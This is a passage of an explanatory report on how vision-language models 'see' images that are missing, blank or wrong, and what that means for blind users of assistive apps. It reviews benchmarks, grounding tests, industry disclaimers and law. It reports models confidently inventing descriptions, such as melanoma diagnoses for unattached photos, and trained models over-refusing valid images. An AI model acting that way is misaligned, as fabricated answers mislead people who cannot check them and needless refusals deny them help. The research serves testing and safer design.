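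| Edit | Change only the feature the question is about | Pairs with both answers right | How the model copes with poor photos |
| Masking | Hide the relevant part, then an irrelevant part | How often the answer changes in each case | Whether the model read the visible part correctly |
| Location | Find which part the model used and compare it with human marking | Overlap between the two | Whether that part produced the answer |

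### Removing the image

Asadi and colleagues asked models visual questions with the images removed and found that the models confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time. For example, when asked how many people were in a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered exactly 98. The questions covered 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, number plates and handwriting. GPT-5 judged the replies and accepted any that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty.

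The team also gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 six standard benchmarks, once with the images and once without. They defined a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was towards the top of that range for medical ones.

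The score doesn't subtract what a model would get by luck. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that tossed a coin without the scans and was right 80% of the time with them would have a mirage score of 62.5%, although it had learned nothing from the wording of the questions. If $g$ is the accuracy of random guessing, a fairer version is

$$\frac{A_{\text{without}} - g}{A_{\text{with}} - g}$$

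The table applies both formulas to results that Asadi and colleagues report for three benchmarks. It assumes four options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Mirage score | With chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 | 45 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 | 35 |
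| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 | 52 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

These results seem to contradict the paper's statement that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and adding them raised its accuracy by 36.7 points. But both models did much better than chance without images.

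GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. In MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of the 30 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues conclude that when the model proceeds as if it had an image, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing.

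The comparison covered only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, so the wording may explain some of the drop. Still, benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess, and this result suggests that this method will miss some of them.

### What a high score without images means

A high mirage score may reflect the benchmark more than the model. If a question's wording reveals the answer, a model can answer correctly without the photo and still use the photo when it has one. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

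The wording of a question can give away the answer, even without the image. In one experiment, a small text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Training without images can raise a model's visual scores. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) added a training phase in which models practised answering visual questions with the images withheld. One model's average over 16 visual benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 39.6, but its score for reading text and charts fell from 23.6 to 22.6. A developer who went by the average would have chosen the version that was worse at reading text, the task participants in the 2024 diary study most often wanted help with. Han and colleagues advise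 against making the method standard, because models should notice when an image is missing.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by dropping every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in the three benchmarks above. Part of the loss is due to lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, which is below chance, probably because the cleaning had removed the questions it guessed correctly. Dropping only the questions that a model gets right in several attempts without the image would discard fewer good ones.

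Later benchmarks differ widely in how much they depend on images. *Science Edge Evaluation* (August 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions. The models answered 35.5% correctly with the images and 21.0% without them. Only 9.2% of the replies without images mentioned that something was missing.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Reviewers rejected about 85% of the draft questions, and models had to answer in their own words. GPT-6-astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without the pictures and videos, and from 55.6% to 2.4% on the questions about still images. Without the pictures and videos, it passed only four of the 522 questions in all three attempts. Most of its correct answers in that condition were to questions with two possible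 answers, where it picked one and invented supporting detail.

Researchers can therefore write a test that a recent model can't pass without the images. But priors may still influence GPT-6-astra's answers when it has an image, and the test's questions are unlike those that blind people ask.

### When a photo fails to upload

The image can also go missing by accident, if the connection drops during an upload and the app sends the question alone. A sighted person might notice an empty preview, but a blind user who hears a confident answer has no reason to take another photo.

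Common app designs can make models less likely to acknowledge that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the same models acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the interfaces that outside developers use. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a prompt seemed to cancel this advantage. An assistive app might automatically add a similar line to every question, even when the photo hasn't arrived.

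When the researchers also gave models a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described absent images 90% to 100% of the time. Developers might add such an instruction to reduce reliance on priors, which it does slightly, without realizing that it makes a failed upload more dangerous.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of medical image, including a photo of a mole, without attaching any image. They asked about each kind 200 times. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and melanoma was among the most common diagnoses. A person whose photo of a harmless mole failed to upload could be told that it looked like cancer.

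Developers can handle missing photos with ordinary software rather than better AI. The software can confirm that the request contains an image and that the image isn't uniformly black, and tell the user if either check fails. A mix-up in which the app sends an earlier photo is harder to catch, because that photo may be clear.

### Swapping the photo

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested models on 1,000 questions from ten fields, including documents, signs and medical scans. It paired each question with four different images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. A judge model received a description of the image the tested model had been given. The judge counted a reply as a mirage if the reply treated an unsuitable image as evidence, but not if it pointed out the problem or described what the wrong image really showed.

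Before extra training, ten open models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the unsuitable images. The researchers then trained them on questions paired with all four kinds of image, teaching them to decline when the image was one of the three unsuitable kinds. This reduced the rates to between 3% and 18%. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image | Unwanted reply | Before training | After |
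|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Unnecessary refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The extra refusals are a serious drawback. They ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, and reached 44.3% in one run of another model, InternVL3-8B. A developer who reported only the mirage rate would have judged that run a success.

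Wrong images from the same field remained the hardest, and they are the most relevant to assistive apps. A photo of a different medicine box looks suitable for a question about a dose, so the model has to detect that the name on the box is wrong. People also found these cases difficult. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 black images. A substitute image sometimes contains an answer to the question, so testers need to check each one.

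The mirage rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. An instruction to answer directly raised the original model's rate from 44.7% to 89.9% but hardly affected the trained version. Assistive apps have good reason to ask for short, direct answers, because users have to listen to each answer in full.

People who reviewed a sample of replies agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage labels, so the true rates are probably lower. The reviewers' labels still ranked the versions of the model in the same order as the judge's did.

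Miah and colleagues reported mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, which need a different correction. They calculated mirages as a share of all inputs, but one input in four had the right image, so the highest possible rate was 75%. As a share of the inputs without the right image, the rate was about 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 97% for GPT-5.4. The judge checked only for signs of uncertainty, so it may have counted confident, accurate descriptions of the wrong image as mirages.

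Ordinary training helps explain why mirages are so common. A model learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how improbable it found the right answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compares the best possible model that ignores the image with the best possible model that uses it. Their average losses differ by

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{uses}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

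The right-hand side is the amount of information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If half the bananas in the training photos are green and half are yellow, a clear photo adds 1 bit about the colour. If 90% are yellow, it adds only 0.47 bits on average. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains in training from using the photos. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training doesn't teach the model to decline to answer when it gets one.

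An app can run a simple version of the swap test on every question. Miah and colleagues built a detector that compares the question with the photo before the app answers. It let through 8% to 10% of the inputs without the right image and added about 6% to the response time.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly and looking for disagreement was much worse at separating suitable images from unsuitable ones than comparing the question with the image. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, repeated questioning scored 0.61, while comparing the question with the image scored 0.88 on a larger set of examples. Miah and colleagues point out that a suitable image doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

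### Changing only the feature in question

Editing the image matches the definition of a grounded answer most closely, because it changes only the relevant evidence. Examples include the recoloured objects in Visual CounterFact and the pictures of animals with extra legs.

Editing a photo may change more than the intended feature. If the software leaves a faint outline around a recoloured banana, a model might respond to the outline. Testers can check for this by editing the banana with the same software but keeping its colour the same. They can also recolour something irrelevant, such as the tablecloth. In both cases, the answer about the banana should stay the same.

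Most edited images are clear and well lit, so testers should repeat the edits on dark and blurred photos, where a model's priors have more influence on its answers.

### Hiding part of the photo

For the painkiller box, a masking test would cover the printed strength and check whether the model still answered "200 mg". *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) uses this idea to define when an answer is grounded. The model answers with everything in the image, with only the relevant objects, and with only the irrelevant ones. Its answer counts as grounded if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones.

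| What the model receives | A grounded answer | An answer from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photo | "200 mg" | "200 mg" |
| Only the printed strength | "200 mg" | "200 mg" |
| Everything except the printed strength | "I can't read the strength." | "200 mg" |

The rule accepts any change in the answer, so a model that switched to "400 mg" when the strength was hidden would also pass. An assistive system should meet a stricter standard and decline to answer. A model can also pass when its original answer is wrong, for example if it misreads 100 as 200 in both the whole photo and the cropped one.

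The 2023 method represents each image as a list of objects, which makes it easy to delete one. In an ordinary photo, testers have to cover or blur the area, and this alteration may itself change the answer, so they should also hide an irrelevant area of the same size. If hiding the strength changes 80% of the answers and hiding blank cardboard changes 10%, the 70-point difference is better evidence of grounding than the 80% alone. The strength often appears in several places on a box, and testers have to hide all of them.

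### Asking where the evidence is

*Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People*, by Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2022), tested whether models used the right part of blind people's own photos. Crowd workers outlined the region that contained the answer in 9,998 VizWiz photos. The resulting dataset, VizWiz-VQA-Grounding, measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both outlines cover}}{\text{area that at least one outline covers}}$$

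The score measures how much two outlines overlap, from 0% if they are separate to 100% if they are identical. The researchers worked out each model's region from its attention weights, which control how much each part of the image contributes at a given step. Of the six models, the one with the highest overlap averaged 27.4%, or 32.8% on the questions it answered correctly. LXMERT gave more than twice as many correct answers as that model but averaged only 22.1% overlap. The models did worst on questions that required reading or counting.

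These scores depend heavily on the size of the correct region. If a system marked the whole photo every time, its IoU would equal the share of the photo that the correct region covers. On average, that region covered 28% of photos without quality problems, 47% of those with moderate problems and 83% of those with severe ones. The average weighted by the number of test photos in each group is about 33%, so marking the whole photo would have beaten the best model. Region size also explains why models scored higher on worse photos.

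Low overlap between the region a model used and the region crowd workers outlined doesn't prove that the answer is ungrounded. The workers outlined everything that would lead to the answer, such as a whole shirt for a question about its colour. A model that used a quarter of the shirt would score 25%, even though a quarter is plenty to name the colour. The dataset also leaves out unanswerable questions, for which no region would be correct.

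The models tested on VizWiz-VQA-Grounding are long out of date, but the dataset is still useful because its photos and questions come from blind people. Developers of current systems could ask the model for the coordinates of the image region that supports its answer. The model generates these coordinates too, so they may be no more faithful than a spoken reason. To test them, a developer could hide that region and see whether the answer changes.

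### When the wrong regions work just as well

Some researchers tried to improve grounding by training models to depend on image regions people had marked as relevant. Two of these methods, HINT and SCR, raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points on VQA-CP, the dataset in which the common answers differ between training and testing. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions.

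| Regions used in training | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The gains were nearly the same whichever regions the researchers used. When they dropped the regions and penalized the model for every answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training questions, it scored 48.9%.

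Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked by making the model less likely to give answers that were common in its training data. That helps on VQA-CP, where those answers are usually wrong. On VQA v2, where they are often right, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. If the training had improved the model's use of images, accuracy should have risen on both datasets.

The versions trained on relevant regions used relevant regions more often than the other versions did. But the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones only 30% of the time with HINT and 20% with SCR.

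Claims about better grounding need a control in which the supposed cause is absent. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* includes several. A model trained to refuse unanswerable questions, but not shown any wrong or blank images during training, still had a mirage rate of 77%. Training with randomly chosen wrong images worked about as well as training with similar ones, with a rate of about 6% in both cases. These results support the claim that practice with unsuitable images produced the improvement, but not that the images had to be hard to tell apart.

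### Evidence from inside the models

All these tests compare outputs. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked instead for signs of mirages in the internal states of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while the models had the image. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as normal if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer.

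They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal state. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they used rewordings of the same question about the same image that had led to different labels. Across all the questions, the probes were right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 65% and 52% of the time. The internal states seem to contain some information about mirages that the wording doesn't.

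Probes that used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image scored much higher, at 92% and 77%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the labels also depend on how much the model's answers change when the image is removed.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the text alone, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. In the banana example, the first kind of model would answer "yellow" from the word "banana", while the second would represent a yellow banana that wasn't in the photo. Removing predictable questions from the training data might help with the first cause but not the second.

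The researchers present this as a hypothesis. Their labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the photo, since a model can use a photo properly and still give an answer it could have guessed without one. They also didn't change the model's internal states to see whether the answers changed.

A developer without access to a model's internal states could ask it what it relied on and then check. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes how to do this by asking the model which of two inputs its answer rests on and what it would have answered from each alone, and by also running it with one input withheld. If the model says it relied on the photo but gives the same answer without it, the developer has reason to doubt its account.

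### A test plan for an assistive system

The most relevant test would use blind people's own photos and questions. A developer could pay a varied group of blind and low-vision people to use the app at home for several weeks and share their conversations. The test set should keep the blurred photos and the questions that no photo could answer, which made up about one in eight in the diary study.

Since VizWiz lacks prescriptions and financial statements, the developer can send participants empty medicine boxes and invented bank statements to photograph. The developer knows what is printed on them, and so knows the right answer even when a photo is blurry. The developer should keep the test set private, as Asadi and colleagues recommend for benchmarks, because future models may be trained on anything public.

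Participants should also photograph pairs of similar objects that differ in one important way, such as a 200 mg and a 400 mg box of the same drug, a yellow and a green banana, or a shirt with all its buttons and one with a button missing. Like edited images, these pairs test whether the answer changes when a relevant detail changes, but they look natural and include the poor lighting and framing of real use. Each participant should photograph both objects under the same conditions and ask the same question about each.

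The developer then runs each question through the complete app several times.

| What the app receives | What it should do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The original photo | Answer correctly, or decline if the photo lacks the answer | False answers and unnecessary refusals |
| No photo, as after a failed upload | Report that no photo arrived | Invented answers |
| A black photo, as from a covered lens | Ask for another photo | Invented answers |
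| The same person's photo of a similar item | Explain that it shows something else | Answers given as if it were the right item |
| Two matched objects, one at a time | Answer both correctly | Pairs with both right, and errors that give the usual answer |
| The photo with the evidence hidden | Decline | Answers that stay the same |
| The photo with an irrelevant area hidden | Give the original answer | Answers that change |

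Testing the complete app matters because a line in its prompt, such as an instruction to answer directly, can greatly increase the number of invented answers. Developers should report false answers and refusals together, since an app that refused every question would give no false answers. They should also report results separately for medicine labels, other text, colours and objects, so that good results on easy questions don't hide dangerous errors.

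Testing high-stakes questions takes large samples. If an app's true error rate on medicine labels were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 299 labels in a row right (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer therefore needs to test about 300 labels with no errors. This assumes that the errors are independent. Thirty photos from each of ten people would be weaker evidence than one photo from each of 300, because one person's photos tend to share the same lighting and camera.

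The developer should repeat the tests whenever the app's model or prompt changes. If results improve after training, the developer can check whether the app has learned to use images better by comparing it with a version trained the same way but with mismatched photos or regions.

Users can run one of these tests by covering the camera with a thumb and asking for an expiry date. An app that gives a date has failed, but one that declines has passed only the easiest test. After the extra training in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never answered when given a black image, but it still answered about a quarter of the time when given a wrong image from the same field as the correct one.

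## What developers are asked to guarantee, and by whom

A developer could run all of these tests before releasing an app. But when companies tell users about reliability, they mostly say what not to use their products for.

### What companies rule out

Warnings about confident errors in these tools go back to at least 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on an early vision-language model, describes how Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI that March with nearly 200 blind and low-vision people. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Some complained that the model made basic errors with misleading confidence, such as listing an item that wasn't on a menu.

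These errors became noticeably rarer and less severe during the test, but OpenAI gave no rate for them. It did report that GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photos, which is a separate risk. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the app to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street. It also let them switch to a human volunteer. OpenAI considered the model unfit for any medical function.

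Be My Eyes has since turned its warnings into contract terms. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree not to rely on Be My AI for these purposes and lose the right to use the app if they break the agreement. The table compares these terms with Microsoft's *Seeing AI User Manual* (2024), a safety guide from Meta, and Google's limits as reported in Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility*.

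| Product | Uses the company rules out |
|---|---|
| Be My AI | Emergencies; medical matters such as reading a prescription dose; checking for allergens; anything else critical to health or safety; replacing a cane or guide dog |
| Seeing AI | Learning about one's surroundings mainly or only through the app; any situation where the user could come to harm; managing a medical condition |
| Guided Vision | Navigation; detecting obstacles; replacing a cane |
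| Meta Ray-Ban Display | "Critical or life-saving activities" |

Microsoft's limits are the broadest. Taken literally, its manual would rule out many everyday uses, such as reading the label on a bottle of cleaning fluid or the cooking time for chicken, because a misreading could harm the user. Microsoft also makes users responsible for judging whether conditions are suitable, although a blind person may not know that a room is too dark for the camera.

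Meta's guide covers only its glasses with a built-in display. In it, Meta tells wearers to compare walking directions with their surroundings and to follow posted signs if the two disagree, which doesn't help someone who can't see the signs. On its page for blind customers, Meta promises "Confidence in every step" and doesn't mention that descriptions can be wrong.

According to Meta's *How AI Glasses Are Empowering People With Disabilities* (2025), US rehabilitation centres for blind veterans use Meta's glasses, so the company helped develop a training guide for them. The Blinded Veterans Association's *Meta Glasses Training Guide for Blind and Low Vision Users* (2025) warns that the first answer may be wrong, but its remedy is to try again or ask a more specific question. It tells wearers to identify a banknote by asking for the value of the bill they are holding, and says the glasses "will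 give you the correct answer".

A clearer question can prevent a misunderstanding, but it can't correct a number the model has misread. US banknotes are all the same size, so a blind person can't check a note's value by touch. The guide also explains how to have documents read aloud, and it doesn't rule out medicine labels. Wearers who trust the advice to ask clearer questions may blame their own wording for the model's mistakes, as some users blame their photos.

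### What people do with them anyway

Many people use AI for tasks that these documents prohibit. The survey by Garg and colleagues showed that people use it to read medication labels. Navigation is another common use. In an interview for *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt* (Köver, 2026), Christiane Möller, legal counsel of the German Federation of the Blind and Partially Sighted (DBSV), said that many blind people use Meta's glasses for orientation, for example to find a particular staircase on a square. Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs* repeats Meta's account of a blind veteran who uses the glasses to navigate airports.

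Using these apps for navigation does not always break the developers' rules. Be My Eyes forbids users to replace a cane with its app, but they can still detect obstacles with a cane and ask the app where the stairs are. Google tells people not to rely on Guided Vision for navigation at all.

Permitted and prohibited uses can involve the same food packet. Digital Matters reports that Google promotes Guided Vision for reading nutrition labels, and SMARTmania's *Gemini a asistované vidění* adds that users can ask which dishes on a menu contain no meat. Be My Eyes prohibits using its AI to check for allergens. The nutrition table and the ingredients are often side by side, so a user who asks an app about calories may hear the ingredients in the same reply, and a user with a nut allergy is unlikely to ignore them.

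### What the law requires

Several bodies of law could apply to a general AI assistant that a blind person uses as a visual aid, but none appears to set a maximum error rate for its answers or to require an explanation of each answer.

| Law | Does it reach such an assistant? | Accuracy or explanation duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical device rules | Only if the maker intends a medical purpose, which can include compensating for a disability | The device must perform as intended, but the rules set no error rate |
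| EU AI Act | Yes, though probably not as a high-risk system | Accuracy duties apply only to high-risk systems |
| European Accessibility Act | It covers phones and many consumer services | It concerns whether disabled people can use them, not whether an AI's answers are true |
| US medical device rules | Only if the maker intends a medical use | Simple electronic vision aids generally need no review before sale |
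| Americans with Disabilities Act | It covers employers, public bodies and businesses that serve the public | Human readers they provide must read accurately |
| Product liability law | Possibly, after an injury | It sets no error rate in advance |

Similar apps can have different legal status under the medical device rules. Microsoft declares Seeing AI a class I medical device, the EU's lowest-risk class, while Google states that Guided Vision is not a medical device, although both apps describe a blind person's surroundings. Their status depends on the purpose the maker intends. The Association of Optometrists' *Regulated AI and software as a medical device* explains that UK law uses the same test. Advertising can be evidence of that purpose, so a disclaimer may not be enough to show that an app is not a medical device.

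If an assistive app counts as a medical device, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires its manufacturer to reduce risks in a fixed order. The manufacturer must first make the design as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. For the painkiller box, a safely designed app would decline to give the strength if glare covered it. A protective measure might be a spoken alert about the glare, and a warning in the manual would come last.

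Microsoft's manual alone can't show whether the company followed this order. It tells users to report serious incidents to Microsoft and to the national authority, which could build up a record of injuries. But users can report only the mistakes they discover, as with surveys. The manual also states that a clinical evaluation found the app safe and effective for its intended use, and that no known intolerable risks remain. Because so many uses are ruled out, these statements provide little assurance about how people actually use the app.

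The EU's medical device rules and its AI Act can apply to the same product, as the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) confirms. According to BSI's *Shaping trust in AI*, a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if it needs an outside assessment, as devices in class IIa or above do. Makers of most class I devices assess the products themselves, so Seeing AI probably isn't high-risk on this basis. The Act also lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, but describing photos for blind people is not on the list.

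Even high-risk systems do not have to meet the AI Act's accuracy requirements yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for regulated products. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, such as a refused loan, but this right does not cover answers to visual questions.

US disability law comes closest to setting an accuracy standard, but the standard applies to human readers. If a hospital provides one for a blind patient, federal rules require someone who can read "effectively, accurately, and impartially". The rule does not cover an app the patient chose, but it gives the patient a reason to object if the hospital offers a general AI assistant in place of a reader.

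Liability law applies only after someone gets hurt. Be My Eyes asks users to waive all claims over Be My AI's output "in every jurisdiction around the world" and caps its liability at $10,000, while acknowledging that some places don't allow such limits. The EU's new product liability directive is one reason to doubt that the waiver is enforceable. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, it covers software and doesn't let companies exclude liability to injured people by contract. In the United States, liability differs by state, and courts haven't settled when an AI's output counts as a product.

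An injured user would still have to show that the app gave a wrong answer and that this caused the injury. Be My Eyes' *Privacy Policy* states that the company stores photos and questions, so evidence may exist. But a user who never learns that the app misread a dose has no reason to ask for that evidence.

### What blind people's representatives ask for

Möller doesn't own Meta's glasses, but she believes they can make blind people considerably more independent. She would not use them to read a newspaper, because AI systems interpret and rearrange text instead of reading it word for word. Other apps are better at reading text word for word, but they often can't connect to the glasses.

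Word-for-word reading also makes errors easier to find. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) points out that if a screen reader mispronounces a name, the user can check the original text letter by letter. Users can't check a generated description this way because it has no original text. The same article quotes Alex Katsarakes of the American Foundation for the Blind, who calls an inaccurate caption that a blind reader can't check "a breakdown in trust".

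For food packaging or an operating manual, Möller mainly wants the output to be correct, but for a letter from the bank she also wants to know whether anyone else is reading it. She calls it a dilemma that blind people may have to give up privacy to participate more, and stresses that this applies to all AI products, not only Meta's.

If every general assistant had to meet the standards of a specialist device, some companies might charge more or stop offering answers to visual questions. Kelley, writing in the American Foundation for the Blind's magazine, notes that Meta didn't design its glasses for blind people and considers their usefulness a lucky accident. He gives this as a reason the glasses, which start at under $300, are reasonably priced compared with smart glasses made for people with impaired vision.

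These statements come from individual representatives and writers, so they are weaker evidence of what blind people want than resolutions members have voted on. Möller distinguishes her choice not to own the glasses from what they can offer others.

### Who should carry the risk

A company that knows its app misreads doses should warn users, but a warning alone leaves all the checking to the person least able to do it. It also gives users little information about how reliable the app is, because "AI can make mistakes" is equally true of a system that is wrong once in four answers and one that is wrong once in ten thousand.

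Strict limits can also be unfair. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes objected that OpenAI's system might blur faces or not describe them. Testers wanted to know what they, their families and the people they met looked like. OpenAI acknowledged that sighted people can get this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror, and it was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone.

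Be My Eyes requires users who deliberately photograph other people to guarantee that each person has agreed to the AI processing of their face. Sighted people can look around a room without permission, but the app sends the faces in a photo to a company's servers. An app could reduce this conflict between access and privacy by describing faces without identifying or storing them.

The usual argument against strict limits is that blind adults should be as free to take risks as sighted adults are. This is a good argument for giving them access, but it also requires companies to publish error rates, since people can't weigh a risk without knowing how large it is. The argument is weaker when someone else would be harmed, such as a guest with an allergy.

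One sensible way to divide responsibility is to assign each risk to the party that can reduce it with the least expense or effort, known in the economics of law as the "cheapest cost avoider". A developer can check that a photo has arrived far more easily than a user can. A medicine maker can put the strength on the box in braille, which would remove the need for a photo. The user can best judge how much a wrong answer would matter.

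This principle is harder to apply when several companies supply one product. A user may wear one company's glasses, run another's app and get answers from a third company's model. Be My Eyes disclaims responsibility for AI technology from third parties, but it chooses the model and can test it on its users' questions. The model's developer may never see those questions, so Be My Eyes should at least do this testing.

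### The cost of reaching a person

Human help is the most obvious safeguard when an AI is unreliable. According to its listing in Apple's app store, Be My Eyes offers free help from volunteers around the clock, and its volunteers speak 185 languages. In March 2026 the company announced that it had a million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers.

There seem to be enough volunteers to check a great many answers. In the 2024 diary study, 20 people asked 156 answerable questions about text in two weeks, or about one per person every two days. If a million users sent such questions to volunteers at that rate, they would make about 560,000 calls a day, and each of the ten million volunteers would get one call every 18 days. Many registered volunteers are surely inactive, but many users are too.

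The greater obstacle is privacy. Be My Eyes records calls, and users grant it a permanent licence to use the recordings, including their voice and likeness, for its business. It forbids users to show volunteers bank details or health information, but makes exceptions for trusted members of a user's own group and for companies that offer support through the app.

Be My Eyes urges users to have a human review important AI answers, even if they broke the rules by asking about a medicine. This advice conflicts with its ban on using any of its services, including the volunteers, for purposes critical to users' health. The man with the painkiller box would therefore arguably break the terms again by showing it to a volunteer. He could ask a pharmacist or a relative instead, but they might not be available late at night.

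In Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026), Aira reports that it has a few hundred trained, paid staff and difficulty finding more. Even if 300 of them each took 100 calls a day, they could handle only about 5% of the calls in the example above. Aira has developed AI models with Google DeepMind and plans to lower its prices because AI is cheaper than staff, but it doesn't intend to replace its staff. Its chief executive, Troy Otillio, said in May 2026 that some tasks were still too hard for AI, such as counting the stairs left in a staircase.

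Aira's staff sometimes consult AI when a question is unfamiliar. This is harmless if they look up what a medicine is for but read the strength on the box themselves. If they pass on an AI's reading of the box, the user still gets an AI's answer, but has more reason to trust it because it comes from a person.

The remaining drawback is delay. A two-minute wait, as in the 2010 VizWiz trial, is short for someone checking a medicine at home but long for someone who needs to know which bus has just pulled in. An app could give a quick AI answer about the bus, but offer a call before stating any dose of the medicine.

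### Requirements that can be tested

It is hard to check whether a system is "safe and effective", but the failures in these studies suggest requirements that a developer could be shown to pass or fail. In the table, "inference" marks a conclusion from the evidence that goes beyond what the named researchers or companies proposed.

| Requirement | What to measure | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
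| Publish error rates by task | False answers about medicine labels, other text, colours and objects, counted separately on blind people's own photos | Inference from the diary study, where error rates differed widely between tasks |
| Decline if the photo lacks the answer | Answers to unanswerable questions, and refusals of answerable ones | Whitehead and colleagues proposed a score that penalizes wrong answers, and Garg and colleagues recommend partial abstention; making this a condition of release is an inference |
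| Change the answer when the evidence changes | Pairs of similar photos with both answers right | Goyal and colleagues built a research dataset from such pairs; requiring the test for products is an inference |
| Report a missing image | Invented answers when no photo arrives | Han and colleagues want models to notice missing images; applying this to the whole app is an inference |
| Offer a route to a person | Waiting time, and the share of requests that reach someone | Be My Eyes has offered one since 2023; a measured standard is an inference |

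Each requirement also needs a pass mark, which should depend on the stakes. Developers shouldn't set these marks alone, because they bear little of the harm. Blind people should help decide how many unnecessary refusals are acceptable to avoid one false answer.

Users should be able to reach a human helper quickly, and the helper should see the photo and the question before hearing the AI's answer, since someone who has just heard "200 mg" may expect that number and misread the label. A developer can test for this by giving helpers some photos with a wrong AI answer and some with no answer, then comparing how often they misread the label.

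Organizations that distribute these products could ask for such results without waiting for a law. Köver reports that Meta is donating 15,000 pairs of glasses to people with impaired vision in Ireland, where the charity Vision Ireland will hand them out and train the users. Before the training starts, Vision Ireland could ask Meta how often the glasses misread a medicine label, and tell the users the answer.
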